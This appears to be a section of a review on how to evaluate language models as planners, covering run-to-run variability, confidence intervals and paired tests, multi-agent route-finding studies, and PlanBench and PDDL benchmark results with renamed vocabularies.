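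When a model writes a program instead of a plan, the results can vary extremely between runs. *Write Once, Plan Many* (2026) had models write planning programs for mazes and other puzzles five separate times. For some methods, the maze success rate, measured from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.55. That is the highest value possible for five runs, and it means that two or three of the programs solved nearly every maze while the others solved almost none.

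A single run can put two methods in the wrong order. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents had to find the causes of software failures. With the weaker of two models, the coding agent Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs, while a second agent scored between 66% and 71%, so either could have come out ahead if each had been run once. With the stronger model, the share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.

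Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on Thinkingbox-style tasks. The average success rate rose from about 52% to 61%, but the number of tasks solved at least once in five or twenty tries did not differ significantly. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

Repeated runs also help distinguish bad luck from inability. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 26 of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts, and 15 of them in all three. On another 18 tasks, which called for a different kind of decision, it failed all 54 attempts.

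In the broadest of these studies, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 165 research tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Results still varied, since tiny rounding differences on the servers can change a model's output. For each task, they calculated consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Consistency stayed low even for recent models, despite large gains in accuracy.

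This measure gives five failures the same perfect score of 1 as five successes, so it has to be read together with accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but some of that consistency may come from failing repeatedly.

Leaving out the failures creates a different problem, a selection effect that can lower an agent's consistency score when the agent improves. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) measures consistency only on tasks that an agent solved at least once. In its example, an agent solves one of three tasks, in two of five runs, so its consistency is 40%. If the agent also solved a second task in one of five runs, that task would count at 20% and bring the average down to 30%.

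### How many instances a claim needs

A model that solves five instances out of five has a score of 100%, but five trials say little about its true success rate. The textbook 95% interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is useless here, since it has a width of zero when p is 1. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a success rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

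If a model solves five out of five trials, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate is about 57% to 100%. A model with a true success rate of 57% would solve all five about 6% of the time. When all n trials succeed, the lower end of the interval is n/(n + 3.84), which is 84% for 20 trials and 96% for 100. Raising it to 99% takes 381 successes with no failures.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on five instances per setting. On an empty map, it solved all five with eight agents and three with sixteen. The confidence interval for three out of five is 23% to 88%, so the drop from 100% to 60% could easily be due to chance.

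Running the same instances again does not fix this. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks of varying difficulty with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure was 7.3 points, because the test still contained only 20 tasks, which might have been unusually easy or hard. For M instances with N runs each, the variance of the average score is

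τ²/M + q/(MN)

where τ² is the variance of the true success rate between instances, and q is the average of p(1 − p), the randomness within an instance. More runs shrink only the second term. If the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the simulation, 20 instances with 20 runs each have an expected standard error of 6.8 points, while 400 instances with one run each have 2.5. A tester with a generator should therefore spend most of the budget on new instances and repeat enough of them to measure reliability. Malek and colleagues accordingly count their 320 instances as the sample size, not the 960 runs, which gives a margin of up to 5.5 points either way.

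If we only want to know how well a model does on one fixed set of instances, τ² drops out, and more runs make the estimate more precise.

### Comparing two systems

In Corrêa and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks and the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234, a gap of 3.1 percentage points. If the two systems had faced separate sets of 360 tasks, the standard error of the gap would be about 3.5 points, and the 95% interval would run from −3.8 to 9.9 points.

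But both systems faced the same tasks, so a paired test is more appropriate. McNemar's test ignores all tasks that both systems solved or both failed. If b tasks were solved only by the first system and c only by the second, it calculates

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

and a value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Here b − c is 11. If the systems had disagreed on just those 11 tasks, z would be 3.3, which is strong evidence of a real difference.

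The published totals for each of the eight domains show that Gemini 3.1 Pro and the planner disagreed far more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead by a total of 45 tasks in four domains and behind by a total of 34 in the other four. At least 79 tasks were therefore solved by only one system, so z is at most 11/√79, or 1.24. A gap this large would occur by chance more than one time in five, so the overall result is best described as a tie. The differences within domains are much larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks in Childsnack, where the planner solved 23, but only 16 in Rovers, where the planner solved 31. With a different mix of domains, the planner could have solved more tasks overall.

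Repeated runs let a tester make paired comparisons on individual tasks, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does to find tasks on which an agent became more or less dependable. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of results before and after training, the average on 104 banking tasks rose by 14.5 points, but the success rate fell on 28 of them. Changes on 46 tasks were statistically significant at the 5% level, while about five would be expected by chance if training had no effect.

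### What a test report should state

- The number of instances, where they came from, and the number of runs per instance, along with the temperature and output limit.
- The strict score, with an interval based on the number of instances.
- How any partial score treats a robot that arrives after a collision.
- For plan quality, whether the ratio uses the optimum or a lower bound, and which instances the average includes.
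- How many instances the model solved in every run, in some runs and in none. Readers can work out pass@k and pass^k from the full counts.
- How the score treats replies that were cut off, unreadable or never returned.
- The result of every run on every instance, so that others can make paired comparisons with systems tested later.

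## What tests on multi-agent routes have found

Few researchers have asked language models to write multi-agent routes and then checked the routes against rules. The most detailed test dates from 2024 and used GPT-4 Turbo. Later studies mostly used small or older models, or combined the model with other programs. There seem to be no published results for the strongest models of late 2026, so the low scores below come from older models and are weak evidence of what current models can do.

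### GPT-4 Turbo in 2024

Chen and colleagues took three maps from the standard MAPF benchmark: an empty 8×8 grid, a 32×32 map of small rooms, and a 32×32 maze. At each time step, GPT-4 Turbo chose one move for every agent from a list of moves that avoided the walls. A checker then looked for collisions with walls or other agents. If it found one, it reported the agents involved to the model, without suggesting a solution, and the model tried the step again.

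A run failed if it took more than three times as many steps as the optimal plan, or if the model got the same step wrong five times in a row after the first correction. For comparison, the model also wrote complete plans in one answer, after reasoning through the problem in text.

| Map | Agents | Success, complete plan | Success, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| Empty | 4 | 0% | 100% |
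| Empty | 8 | 0% | 100% |
| Empty | 16 | 0% | 60% |
| Rooms | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| Rooms | 4 | 0% | 80% |
| Rooms | 8 | 0% | 20% |
| Maze | 2 | 0% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure of complete plans to accumulating errors. Four agents taking eight steps each make 32 moves, and one wrong move is enough to spoil the plan. In the step-by-step version, the model could correct each error before it went on, so the right-hand column shows results for GPT-4 Turbo working with a simulator and a checker. The checker had no rule against two agents swapping places, so some successful plans may have let agents pass through each other.

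The two 10% figures are puzzling because the preprint states that each setting used five scenarios, and five single runs can only produce multiples of 20%. Either some settings had more than five runs, or the figures contain an error.

With so few scenarios, most differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. But two agents always succeeded in the rooms and never in the maze, and that gap is too large to be chance. Two agents rarely get in each other's way on a 32×32 map, so the maze results suggest that GPT-4 Turbo had trouble finding a route for even one agent.

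The journal version of the study, *Solving Multi-Agent Path Finding as an LLM Benchmark* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2025), added a test with one agent, which helps to separate these two difficulties. It also describes how to select a set of problems and organise the exchange between model and checker, so that others can use MAPF as a standard test of reasoning. The overall pattern stayed the same, in that models succeeded with single agents and with several agents on the empty map, but failed on the rooms and the maze.

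### Failure without collisions

Collisions caused almost none of the step-by-step failures. In one run, with 16 agents on the empty map, the model failed to correct a step in time. Every other failed run simply took too many steps. In 77% of the failures, agents moved back and forth within one area, and in the rest they made very long detours. (With five runs per setting, the step-by-step column contains only 12 failures, and no whole number out of 12 gives 77%. The figure presumably includes some of the other experiments.)

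The system carried out a step only after the checker had accepted it, so even the maze runs contained no collisions. A test that counted only collisions would therefore have given the same perfect score to the maze, where the model solved no problems, and the empty map with two agents, where it solved all of them.

Back-and-forth movement is easy to detect if the tester keeps the routes. If all agents are in exactly the same cells at two time steps, the moves in between achieved nothing, and deleting them leaves a shorter plan that is just as valid. With many agents, exact repeats are rare because some agents make progress while others don't, so it helps to count how often each agent returns to a cell it has left. A few returns are normal, as when an agent steps into a side bay to let another pass. It also helps to measure each agent's remaining distance to its goal along the shortest open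 route. Straight-line distance would be misleading in a maze, where the right way often leads away from the goal at first.

Chen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to lost memory. In large or complex scenarios, the exchange between model and checker grew so long that they had to restart it every seven to ten steps from the agents' current positions. Those positions are in theory enough to determine the best way to continue, but GPT-4 Turbo often had to explore to find a route, and each restart erased the record of dead ends it had already tried. A search program avoids retrying dead ends by keeping a list of the states it has visited.

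The successful plans were often easy ones, in which agents could mostly head straight for their goals. GPT-4 Turbo handled even a small conflict inefficiently. In one example, agent 1 must go from (0,2) to (3,1) and agent 2 from (1,3) to (2,0), which takes each of them at least four steps. Any two four-step routes collide. The agents move only right or down on these routes, so both are always on the same diagonal of the grid. Agent 1 starts one column to the left of agent 2 and ends one column to its right. The gap between their columns changes by at most one per step, so at some point it is zero and they share a cell.

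If one agent waits for one step, the agents avoid the conflict and the makespan, the time of the last arrival, is 5. GPT-4 Turbo first sent both agents to (1,2), found the collision when it listed their new positions, and then moved agent 2 left, away from its goal, which gave a makespan of 6. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model did not understand what makespan is. One example is weak evidence for that, although the prompt did ask the model to minimise the time of the last arrival.

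### Changing the map format and the memory

Chen and colleagues ran further experiments on the room map, varying the prompt and the model. The main version used a map drawn in text characters.

| Version | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version (GPT-4 Turbo, 128K tokens of context) | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| No list of legal moves | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Older GPT-4 (8K tokens of context) | 100% | 60% | 0% |
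| Older GPT-4, no list of legal moves | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| List of obstacle coordinates instead of the character map | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Picture instead of the character map | 100% | 20% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-4 Turbo's higher scores to its longer context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. But GPT-4 Turbo also differs in other ways from the model it was compared with, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of context length. A cleaner test would give the same model a long and a short context limit.

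The picture produced the worst results of the three map formats. According to Chen and colleagues, models that saw it could tell there was a wall somewhere in the middle, but not that it ran from, for example, (3,10) to (20,10). All five changes lowered the scores with four and eight agents. However, the largest difference with four agents was four of five scenarios solved versus one of five, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

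The list of legal moves also reduced the number of corrections. In successful runs with four agents, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 1.4 attempts per step with the list and 2.7 without it. Other changes to the prompt, such as bullet points, a worked example, or a request to guess the other agents' intentions, did not help, and some made the older GPT-4 perform much worse.

Speed was a separate obstacle. One time step typically took 15 to 30 seconds, and the checker and other local programs used less than 0.1 seconds of that.

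### Combining a language model with a trained network

Two studies from 2025 tried to make up for these weaknesses by adding a neural network trained on a conventional solver's routes. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners informed Large Language Model for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a graph neural network, which passes information between nearby agents, to copy the moves in optimal plans from conflict-based search. They then trained a small network to merge its output with that of GPT-3.5 Turbo at each time step. With 16 agents on empty maps, the combination succeeded more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, by 9 to 17 percentage points. On the 8×8 map, the success rate rose from 50% to 67.19%.

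It is unclear what these rates measure. Feng and colleagues ran each method ten times per map, so if they counted fully solved runs, the rate for a single map would have to be a multiple of 10%. The 67.19% could be the share of agents that reached their destinations, or an average over several maps.

Their simulator also replaces every illegal move with a wait. If a model proposed only collisions, its agents would stand still, so the finished routes don't show how often the model broke the rules. The result tables compare the combined system with four language models but not with the graph network alone, which had learned to choose moves by itself, so it is unclear whether the language model contributed a lot or almost nothing.

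*Multi-Agent Path Finding via Offline RL and LLM Collaboration* (Atasever, Hong and colleagues, 2025) makes less use of the language model. Each agent normally follows a decision transformer, a network that learns from recorded sequences of observations, moves and rewards. The network's input covers only the 10×10 cells around the agent. Partway through each run, a quarter or half of the agents got new goals, and GPT-4o then chose the moves for five time steps before the network took over again.

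GPT-4o's help raised the success rate by an average of only 2 percentage points. Across the 22 combinations of map size, number of agents and share of changed goals, it raised the rate in 13, lowered it in 6 and made no difference in 3. Atasever and colleagues emphasise that agents turned towards their new goals sooner with GPT-4o's help, while the network alone often kept searching near the old ones. But during its five steps GPT-4o had access to the whole map, which the network never had. A simple shortest-route program with the same access might have helped just as much.

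A run in this study can also count as successful without a valid plan, since Atasever and colleagues report a collision rate only for successful runs. With 64 agents on a 40×40 map and a quarter of the goals changed, the runs with GPT-4o's help had 1.82 collisions per time step and lasted about 151 steps, or roughly 270 collisions per run. Unless the simulator cancelled those moves, a strict checker would have rejected nearly all of these runs.

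### Asking for several plans

The MAPF part of MASTraceBench is closer to a direct test. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with its reasoning mode on, 157 instances and asked it for a complete plan for each one. They compared the model's single answers with the results of several procedures that call the same model repeatedly.

| Procedure | Average share of robots that arrive | Tokens used, relative to one answer |
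|---|---|---|
| One answer | 69.7% | 1.0 |
| Three answers and a majority vote | 72.9% | 3.0 |
| One answer, then criticism and revision | 75.2% | 2.4 |
| Three answers, with five reviewers choosing one | 77.1% | 8.6 |
| Three answers, revised after each copy of the model sees the others | 77.3% | 5.1 |
| CLEARS | 78.7% | 8.5 |

CLEARS, a method developed by Li and colleagues, splits each plan into separate claims, has the copies of the model endorse or challenge one another's claims, and writes a new plan based on the results. Another kind of debate, in which one copy had to oppose the other's plan, scored 67.5%, slightly less than a single answer did.

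The share of fully solved instances can't be calculated from these percentages. If every instance had three robots, for example, an arrival rate of 69.7% could mean that the model fully solved anywhere from 9% to 70% of the instances. At the low end, it would bring exactly two of the three robots to their goals in each remaining instance.

Voting works badly here because an instance can have a huge number of good plans. The three answers were identical in only 3.5% of cases, and often no two matched. The best of the three plans scored 11.6 points higher on average than the one the vote selected. Always picking the best plan would have given an arrival rate of about 84.5%, well above that of CLEARS, using about a third as many tokens. An ordinary route checker could have made that choice almost instantly, since counting the robots that arrive requires only the map, the goals and the plan.

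Li and colleagues also found that discussion between copies of the model mostly brought weak plans up to the level of the best first attempt. It rarely produced a plan better than that attempt, and it sometimes made the best plan worse.

### One agent on a known map

In the maze, GPT-4 Turbo failed at the part of MAPF that involves finding a route for one agent, and newer models have done much better at it. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave models maps drawn in text characters and asked for a route both as a drawing on the map and as a list of coordinates. To pass, an answer had to reach the goal, avoid obstacles, move only up, down, left or right, leave the rest of the map unchanged, and show the same route in both forms. The route did not have to be the shortest.

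Each model attempted each map 100 times. On the last two maps, question marks hid the contents of some cells. A model could assume that these cells were open or blocked, but it had to stick to its assumption. On the second of these maps, every route to the goal crossed a hidden cell, so a model that assumed hidden cells were blocked had to answer that no route existed.

| Map | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
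|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 66% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Normal | 100% | 93% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard | 100% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden cells, first map | 100% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden cells, second map | 93% | 56% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 passed every run on the three fully known maps, sometimes with different routes on the same map. The models failed in different ways:

- Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o often drew routes that stopped partway.
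- Llama 3 8B damaged the map itself and marked its broken routes with the wrong symbols.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash frequently crossed obstacles or garbled the map on the second map with hidden cells.
- GPT-5 failed seven runs on that same map, at least two of them because it moved diagonally.

The 100 runs per map measure repeatability much better than general ability. Han and colleagues give GPT-5 a 95% confidence interval of 96% to 100% on each fully known map, but that interval applies only to those maps. Gemini 2.5 Flash did far worse on the easy map than on the normal one, which shows how much a single map can matter. Models also had to redraw the map, which makes some failures ambiguous, because a model could list a correct route in coordinates and still fail for leaving out a space in the drawing.

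### Types of route failure

Models other than GPT-4 Turbo also get stuck. *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) placed seven agents, all run by the same language model, in a building with four rooms. Each agent chose its own moves and had to walk to various places and complete tasks. GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the open-weight models tested, completed about half of its tasks. It completed all of them when a conventional route planner suggested each move, so its main problem was finding the way. Even with these suggestions, most of the other models took routes more than twice as long as necessary.

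SocialGrid's software labels common failures. Some agents alternate between a few positions or walk back and forth along a corridor. Others turn left and right on the spot, do nothing, open and close the same door, or repeat an action that doesn't work.

The table combines these with the failures from the other studies and gives the result that a basic route checker would report.

| Failure | Checker's result | Study |
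|---|---|---|
| Moving back and forth | Goal not reached | Chen and colleagues, Shindo and colleagues |
| Standing still or repeating a useless action | Goal not reached | Shindo and colleagues |
| Route stops partway | Goal not reached | Han and colleagues |
| Very long detour | Valid, unless there is a step limit | Chen and colleagues |
| Crossing an obstacle | Obstacle | Han and colleagues |
| Diagonal move | Illegal move | Han and colleagues |
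| Collision between agents | Same-cell or swap conflict | Chen and colleagues, Atasever and colleagues |
| Damaged copy of the map | Valid, if the coordinates are right | Han and colleagues |

Three different failures all produce the result "goal not reached", and they need different fixes. An agent that moves back and forth may need a record of where it has been, while a route that stops partway may only need a higher output limit. Testers should keep the full routes, because the result alone doesn't show which failure occurred.

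### The closest results from late 2026

The closest recent result comes from *Local Work, Global Progress* (October 2026), in which three agents based on GPT-OSS-120B plan routes for nine robots. Each agent handles three robots and receives a map, a timeline, drawings of known collisions, and the attempts already checked. A plan's score is the robots' total travel time plus 100 for a collision. In one example, a correction removed the last collision and lowered the score from 244 to 144, the best possible value.

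That is much better than GPT-4 Turbo's record with eight agents in the room map, but this problem is easier in one respect. The robots' individual shortest routes also add up to 144, so in the best plan no robot has to wait or make a detour, unlike in the corridor with the side bay. The robots still have to choose shortest routes that don't conflict. GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model from 2025, well behind the best models of late 2026.

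Other good results come from tasks other than writing routes. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (2025), agents based on GPT-4.1 decided which agent should go to which goal and came close to the best possible makespan. Eder and colleagues' coding agent developed a program that can direct 800 robots, but no language model chooses the robots' moves while the program runs.

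Nobody seems to have published a test in which a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 writes complete routes for several agents. A tester could use Chen and colleagues' eight combinations of map and agent count, with new starts and goals, and add a swap rule to both the prompt and the checker. At 100 instances per combination, the test would need only 800 answers from each model.

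## What tests on formally specified planning have found

Researchers have tested successive generations of models on similar planning problems written in PDDL since 2022, so the record is much fuller for these problems than for multi-agent routes. The early models failed on problems that most people can solve. By 2026, the best model tested solved about as many competition-style tasks as the best classical planners.

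### Stacking blocks

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) introduced *PlanBench*, which they believed was the first benchmark built to test language models on planning. Its best-known part is Blocksworld, a classic problem with a few blocks on a table and a hand that can hold one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it, but it can't move a block that has another on top. The goal is a particular arrangement, such as the orange block on the blue one.

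The prompt explained the rules in English and included one solved example. A program then translated the model's plan into PDDL with fixed templates, and a validator checked it. The 600 instances were small, with at most five blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 actions. InstructGPT-3 solved 41 of them and GPT-4 solved 206, or 34%.

People did much better. In the companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, and 39 wrote a valid plan. Of those plans, 35 were also as short as possible, although nobody had asked for that.

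Other parts of PlanBench suggest that GPT-4 fails partly because it often gets the positions of the blocks wrong after a series of actions, and those positions determine which actions are still possible. When the prompt contained a starting state and a list of legal actions, GPT-4 described the resulting state correctly in only 191 of 600 cases.

GPT-4's plans had missing steps as well as illegal actions. Valmeekam and colleagues also graded the plans under much looser rules, which ignored all preconditions and let no action undo anything, and about 39% still failed. Under those rules, a plan can fail only if it never achieves some part of the goal. After extra training on 1,000 solved problems, GPT-3 solved 122 of the 600 instances, up from 6.

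### Replacing the words

Familiar names such as "block" may let a model guess a plan without working through the stated rules. To test this, Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names of actions and facts. One version used misleading words, so that "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and the fact that the hand is empty became "harmony". Another used random strings of letters and digits. Such renaming makes no difference to a classical planner. Drew McDermott had introduced it at the 1998 planning competition to check that the competing programs worked on any domain.

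It made an enormous difference to GPT-4. The table shows how many of the 600 instances it solved with each kind of prompt.

| Prompt | Ordinary words | Misleading words | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Rules and one solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| Example that also lists the state before and after each action | 214 | 54 | not tested |

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching, since a model that was reasoning should still succeed when the names change. That is plausible for GPT-4. However, the 50 people in the study saw only the ordinary words, so it doesn't show how many of them could have planned with replacement names such as "attack" and "feast".

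In the same study, GPT-4 retried 50 block problems that it had failed on its first try. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, it solved 82% of them, which is more impressive than the same figure would be for a random sample.

### o1 and DeepSeek R1

In late 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 brought a large improvement. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to produce a long working-out before they answer. The PlanBench researchers' page *LLMs and Planning* lists these results for prompts without a solved example:

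| Model | Ordinary words | Misleading words | Random names | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.1% | 43.3% | 25.8% | 53.6% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% | 23.65% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% | – | – |

The first three columns use the 600 small Blocksworld problems. o1-preview and R1 solved nearly all of them when they were written in ordinary words, and were the first models to solve a substantial share of the renamed versions. Their scores still fell by about half or more when the words changed. By then the problems had been public for more than two years, so contamination may also account for some of the 99%.

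On the 110 harder problems in the last column, R1 did more than twice as well as o1-preview, although it was behind on the renamed problems. Both the added difficulty and the switch from English to PDDL could have caused the drop from the first column to the last. The switch alone can matter a lot, since GPT-4 had solved 210 of the small problems in English but only 106 of the same problems in PDDL.

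Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025) warn that accuracy alone is misleading in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, the journal study of o1 that also covers R1. Queries to reasoning models were slow, and their cost was high and hard to predict. In one case study, spending the same money on other kinds of extra computation worked just as well. o1 did better still as part of a larger system.

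Models can also fail to recognise that a problem has no solution. o1-preview identified only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld instances, according to earlier work surveyed in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026). A model that always writes a plan can still score well on solvable problems, because they don't test whether it can recognise that no plan exists.

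The near-perfect Blocksworld scores did not carry over to other domains either. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, gave nine models 93 problems from old planning competitions. The best two, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, each solved 63.4%. The classical planner Fast Downward, given ten minutes per problem, solved all but two.

The models did well on problems about blocks and elevators, less well on those about satellites, and badly in two domains with tighter constraints. In one, a robot bartender can hold only one object at a time and needs a clean glass for every drink. In the other, a household robot has a short reach and objects block each other. Extended thinking raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's score by only 5.3 percentage points, or five problems, and increased its average planning time from 29 to 113 seconds. Goebel and Zips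 also found that o1 sometimes made the opposite of the mistake described above, wrongly reporting that a problem had no solution and giving no plan.

### 360 new tasks

The strongest evidence that models have improved comes from a 2025 study by Corrêa and colleagues, revised in 2026 to include newer models. They chose eight domains from the 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, so the exact tasks could not have been in any model's training data. Many were far larger than the tasks in PlanBench. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps.

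Each model got the PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains and a short checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and couldn't use tools, including code execution or a planner. VAL checked every plan. The three classical planners used for comparison were LAMA, the usual baseline in such studies, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes per task on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory.

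| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rearrange blocks | 28 | 26 | 29 | 19 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack: make sandwiches for children, some with allergies | 18 | 31 | 23 | 33 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile: robots paint a pattern on a floor | 10 | 10 | 21 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic: take elevator passengers to their floors | 45 | 45 | 45 | 27 | 35 | 36 |
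| Rovers: collect samples and images on a planet | 34 | 28 | 31 | 9 | 14 | 16 |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto marked cells | 21 | 17 | 22 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15 | 38 | 30 | 38 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport: deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 32 | 33 | 16 | 27 | 30 |
| **All 360 tasks** | **204** | **227** | **234** | **157** | **205** | **245** |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most tasks, but its lead over Scorpion Maidu is small enough to count as a tie. The difference between older and newer models is much larger. Of the 360 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205.

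The models' biggest leads were in Childsnack and Spanner, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute these leads to the repetitive patterns of actions in those domains. Spanner is also hard for many classical planners. Each spanner works only once, and the agent can't go back for more, so it has to collect enough of them on the way to the nuts. Planners often estimate the remaining distance to the goal by assuming that nothing gets used up. One spanner would then be enough for all the nuts, so the estimate gives no reason to pick up a second. A language model only has to infer from the rules that it needs one spanner per nut.

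In Miconic, the classical planners solved every task and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed nine. Fetching the passengers one at a time always works, so finding a strategy is unlikely to be the difficulty. But with up to 470 passengers, a plan can have more than a thousand steps, and one wrong step makes it invalid. Finding a strategy is harder in Sokoban, because a box pushed into a corner can never come out, and a solver may have to explore many sequences of pushes to find one that works. In Rovers, samples, pictures and data transmissions must be divided among several vehicles, and the classical planners solved about twice as many tasks as the best model.

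A model's written working sometimes shows how it reached its plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal arrangement from the bottom up. This always works and takes at most four actions per block. The plan may be much longer than necessary, but the method is sensible when any valid plan counts. The Blocksworld score therefore mostly measures whether the model can carry out a known procedure for hundreds of steps without a mistake. Even so, this is a major advance on GPT-4, which failed most problems with five blocks or fewer. But a programmer could write the same procedure in a few lines, while the classical planners have to search for a plan without any special knowledge of blocks.

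Since the models and planners are good at different domains, they work well together. Running all three planners and keeping any valid plan would solve at least 253 tasks, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with just Scorpion Maidu would solve at least 279. (Both figures add up the better score in each domain, so the true totals could be higher.)

### Random strings

Corrêa and colleagues repeated the whole test with every action, fact and object name replaced by a random string. The number of tasks solved fell from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 205 to 152 for GPT-5, from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek R1 and from 20 to 0 for GPT-4.1.

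The models attempted each task only once, so some of the smaller changes are probably due to chance. For instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 Transport tasks with random names but only 30 with ordinary ones.

Another possible explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro's good result is that it recognised some domains despite the random names and drew on what it had learned about them in training. Its written working showed that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. A grid where an agent pushes boxes, for example, is easy to identify as Sokoban, whatever the boxes are called. The table compares the two groups of domains, each with 180 tasks. Each cell gives the number of tasks solved with ordinary names, then the number solved with random names.

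| Domains | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 73 → 43 | 50 → 12 |
| Not recognised | 141 → 134 | 132 → 109 | 107 → 81 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only seven tasks in the second row, the same number as in the first. If it had depended on recognising the domain, its score should have dropped sharply there. So recognition can't explain the whole result, unless the model also recognised the other domains without writing it down.

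Recognition may still have helped in the four domains in the first row. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 lost 41% and 76% of their solved tasks there, compared with 17% and 24% in the other domains. Perhaps familiar names help models retrieve strategies for famous puzzles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could recover those strategies from the structure of the rules while the other two often could not. The totals alone can't confirm this, because the two groups of domains also differ in difficulty.

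Random names made Gemini 3.1 Pro write much more before it answered, and on some tasks it reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. In a smaller experiment, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the facts in Blocksworld problems. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no facts renamed to 40.0% with all of them renamed. The model in this experiment never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed and illegal actions.

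Debnath and colleagues attribute the drop to the vocabulary because renaming doesn't change the underlying problem or its shortest plans. But a tight limit on answer length can make the drop larger in any renaming test if the model needs more reasoning to handle unfamiliar names, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Researchers should therefore report how many answers reached the limit in each version.

### How far the claim goes

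Corrêa and colleagues write that the question "can LLMs plan?" is being settled, and their results support a yes for this kind of task. One model solved 231 of 360 large new problems with meaningless names, while GPT-4 could not solve such problems with only five blocks. They also state several limits to their findings.

The classical planners usually solve a task within seconds on a single processor core. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run, and the language models as a whole use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners. A company that already has its problem in PDDL can try a classical planner first with very little time and computing power.

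A language model also gives no guarantee that its plan is valid. A classical planner that can't solve a task normally runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, whereas a model may return a plan that looks fine but fails at step 300. VAL can easily reject such plans when the rules exist in PDDL, but the task remains unsolved. Gemini 3.1 Pro found no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks.

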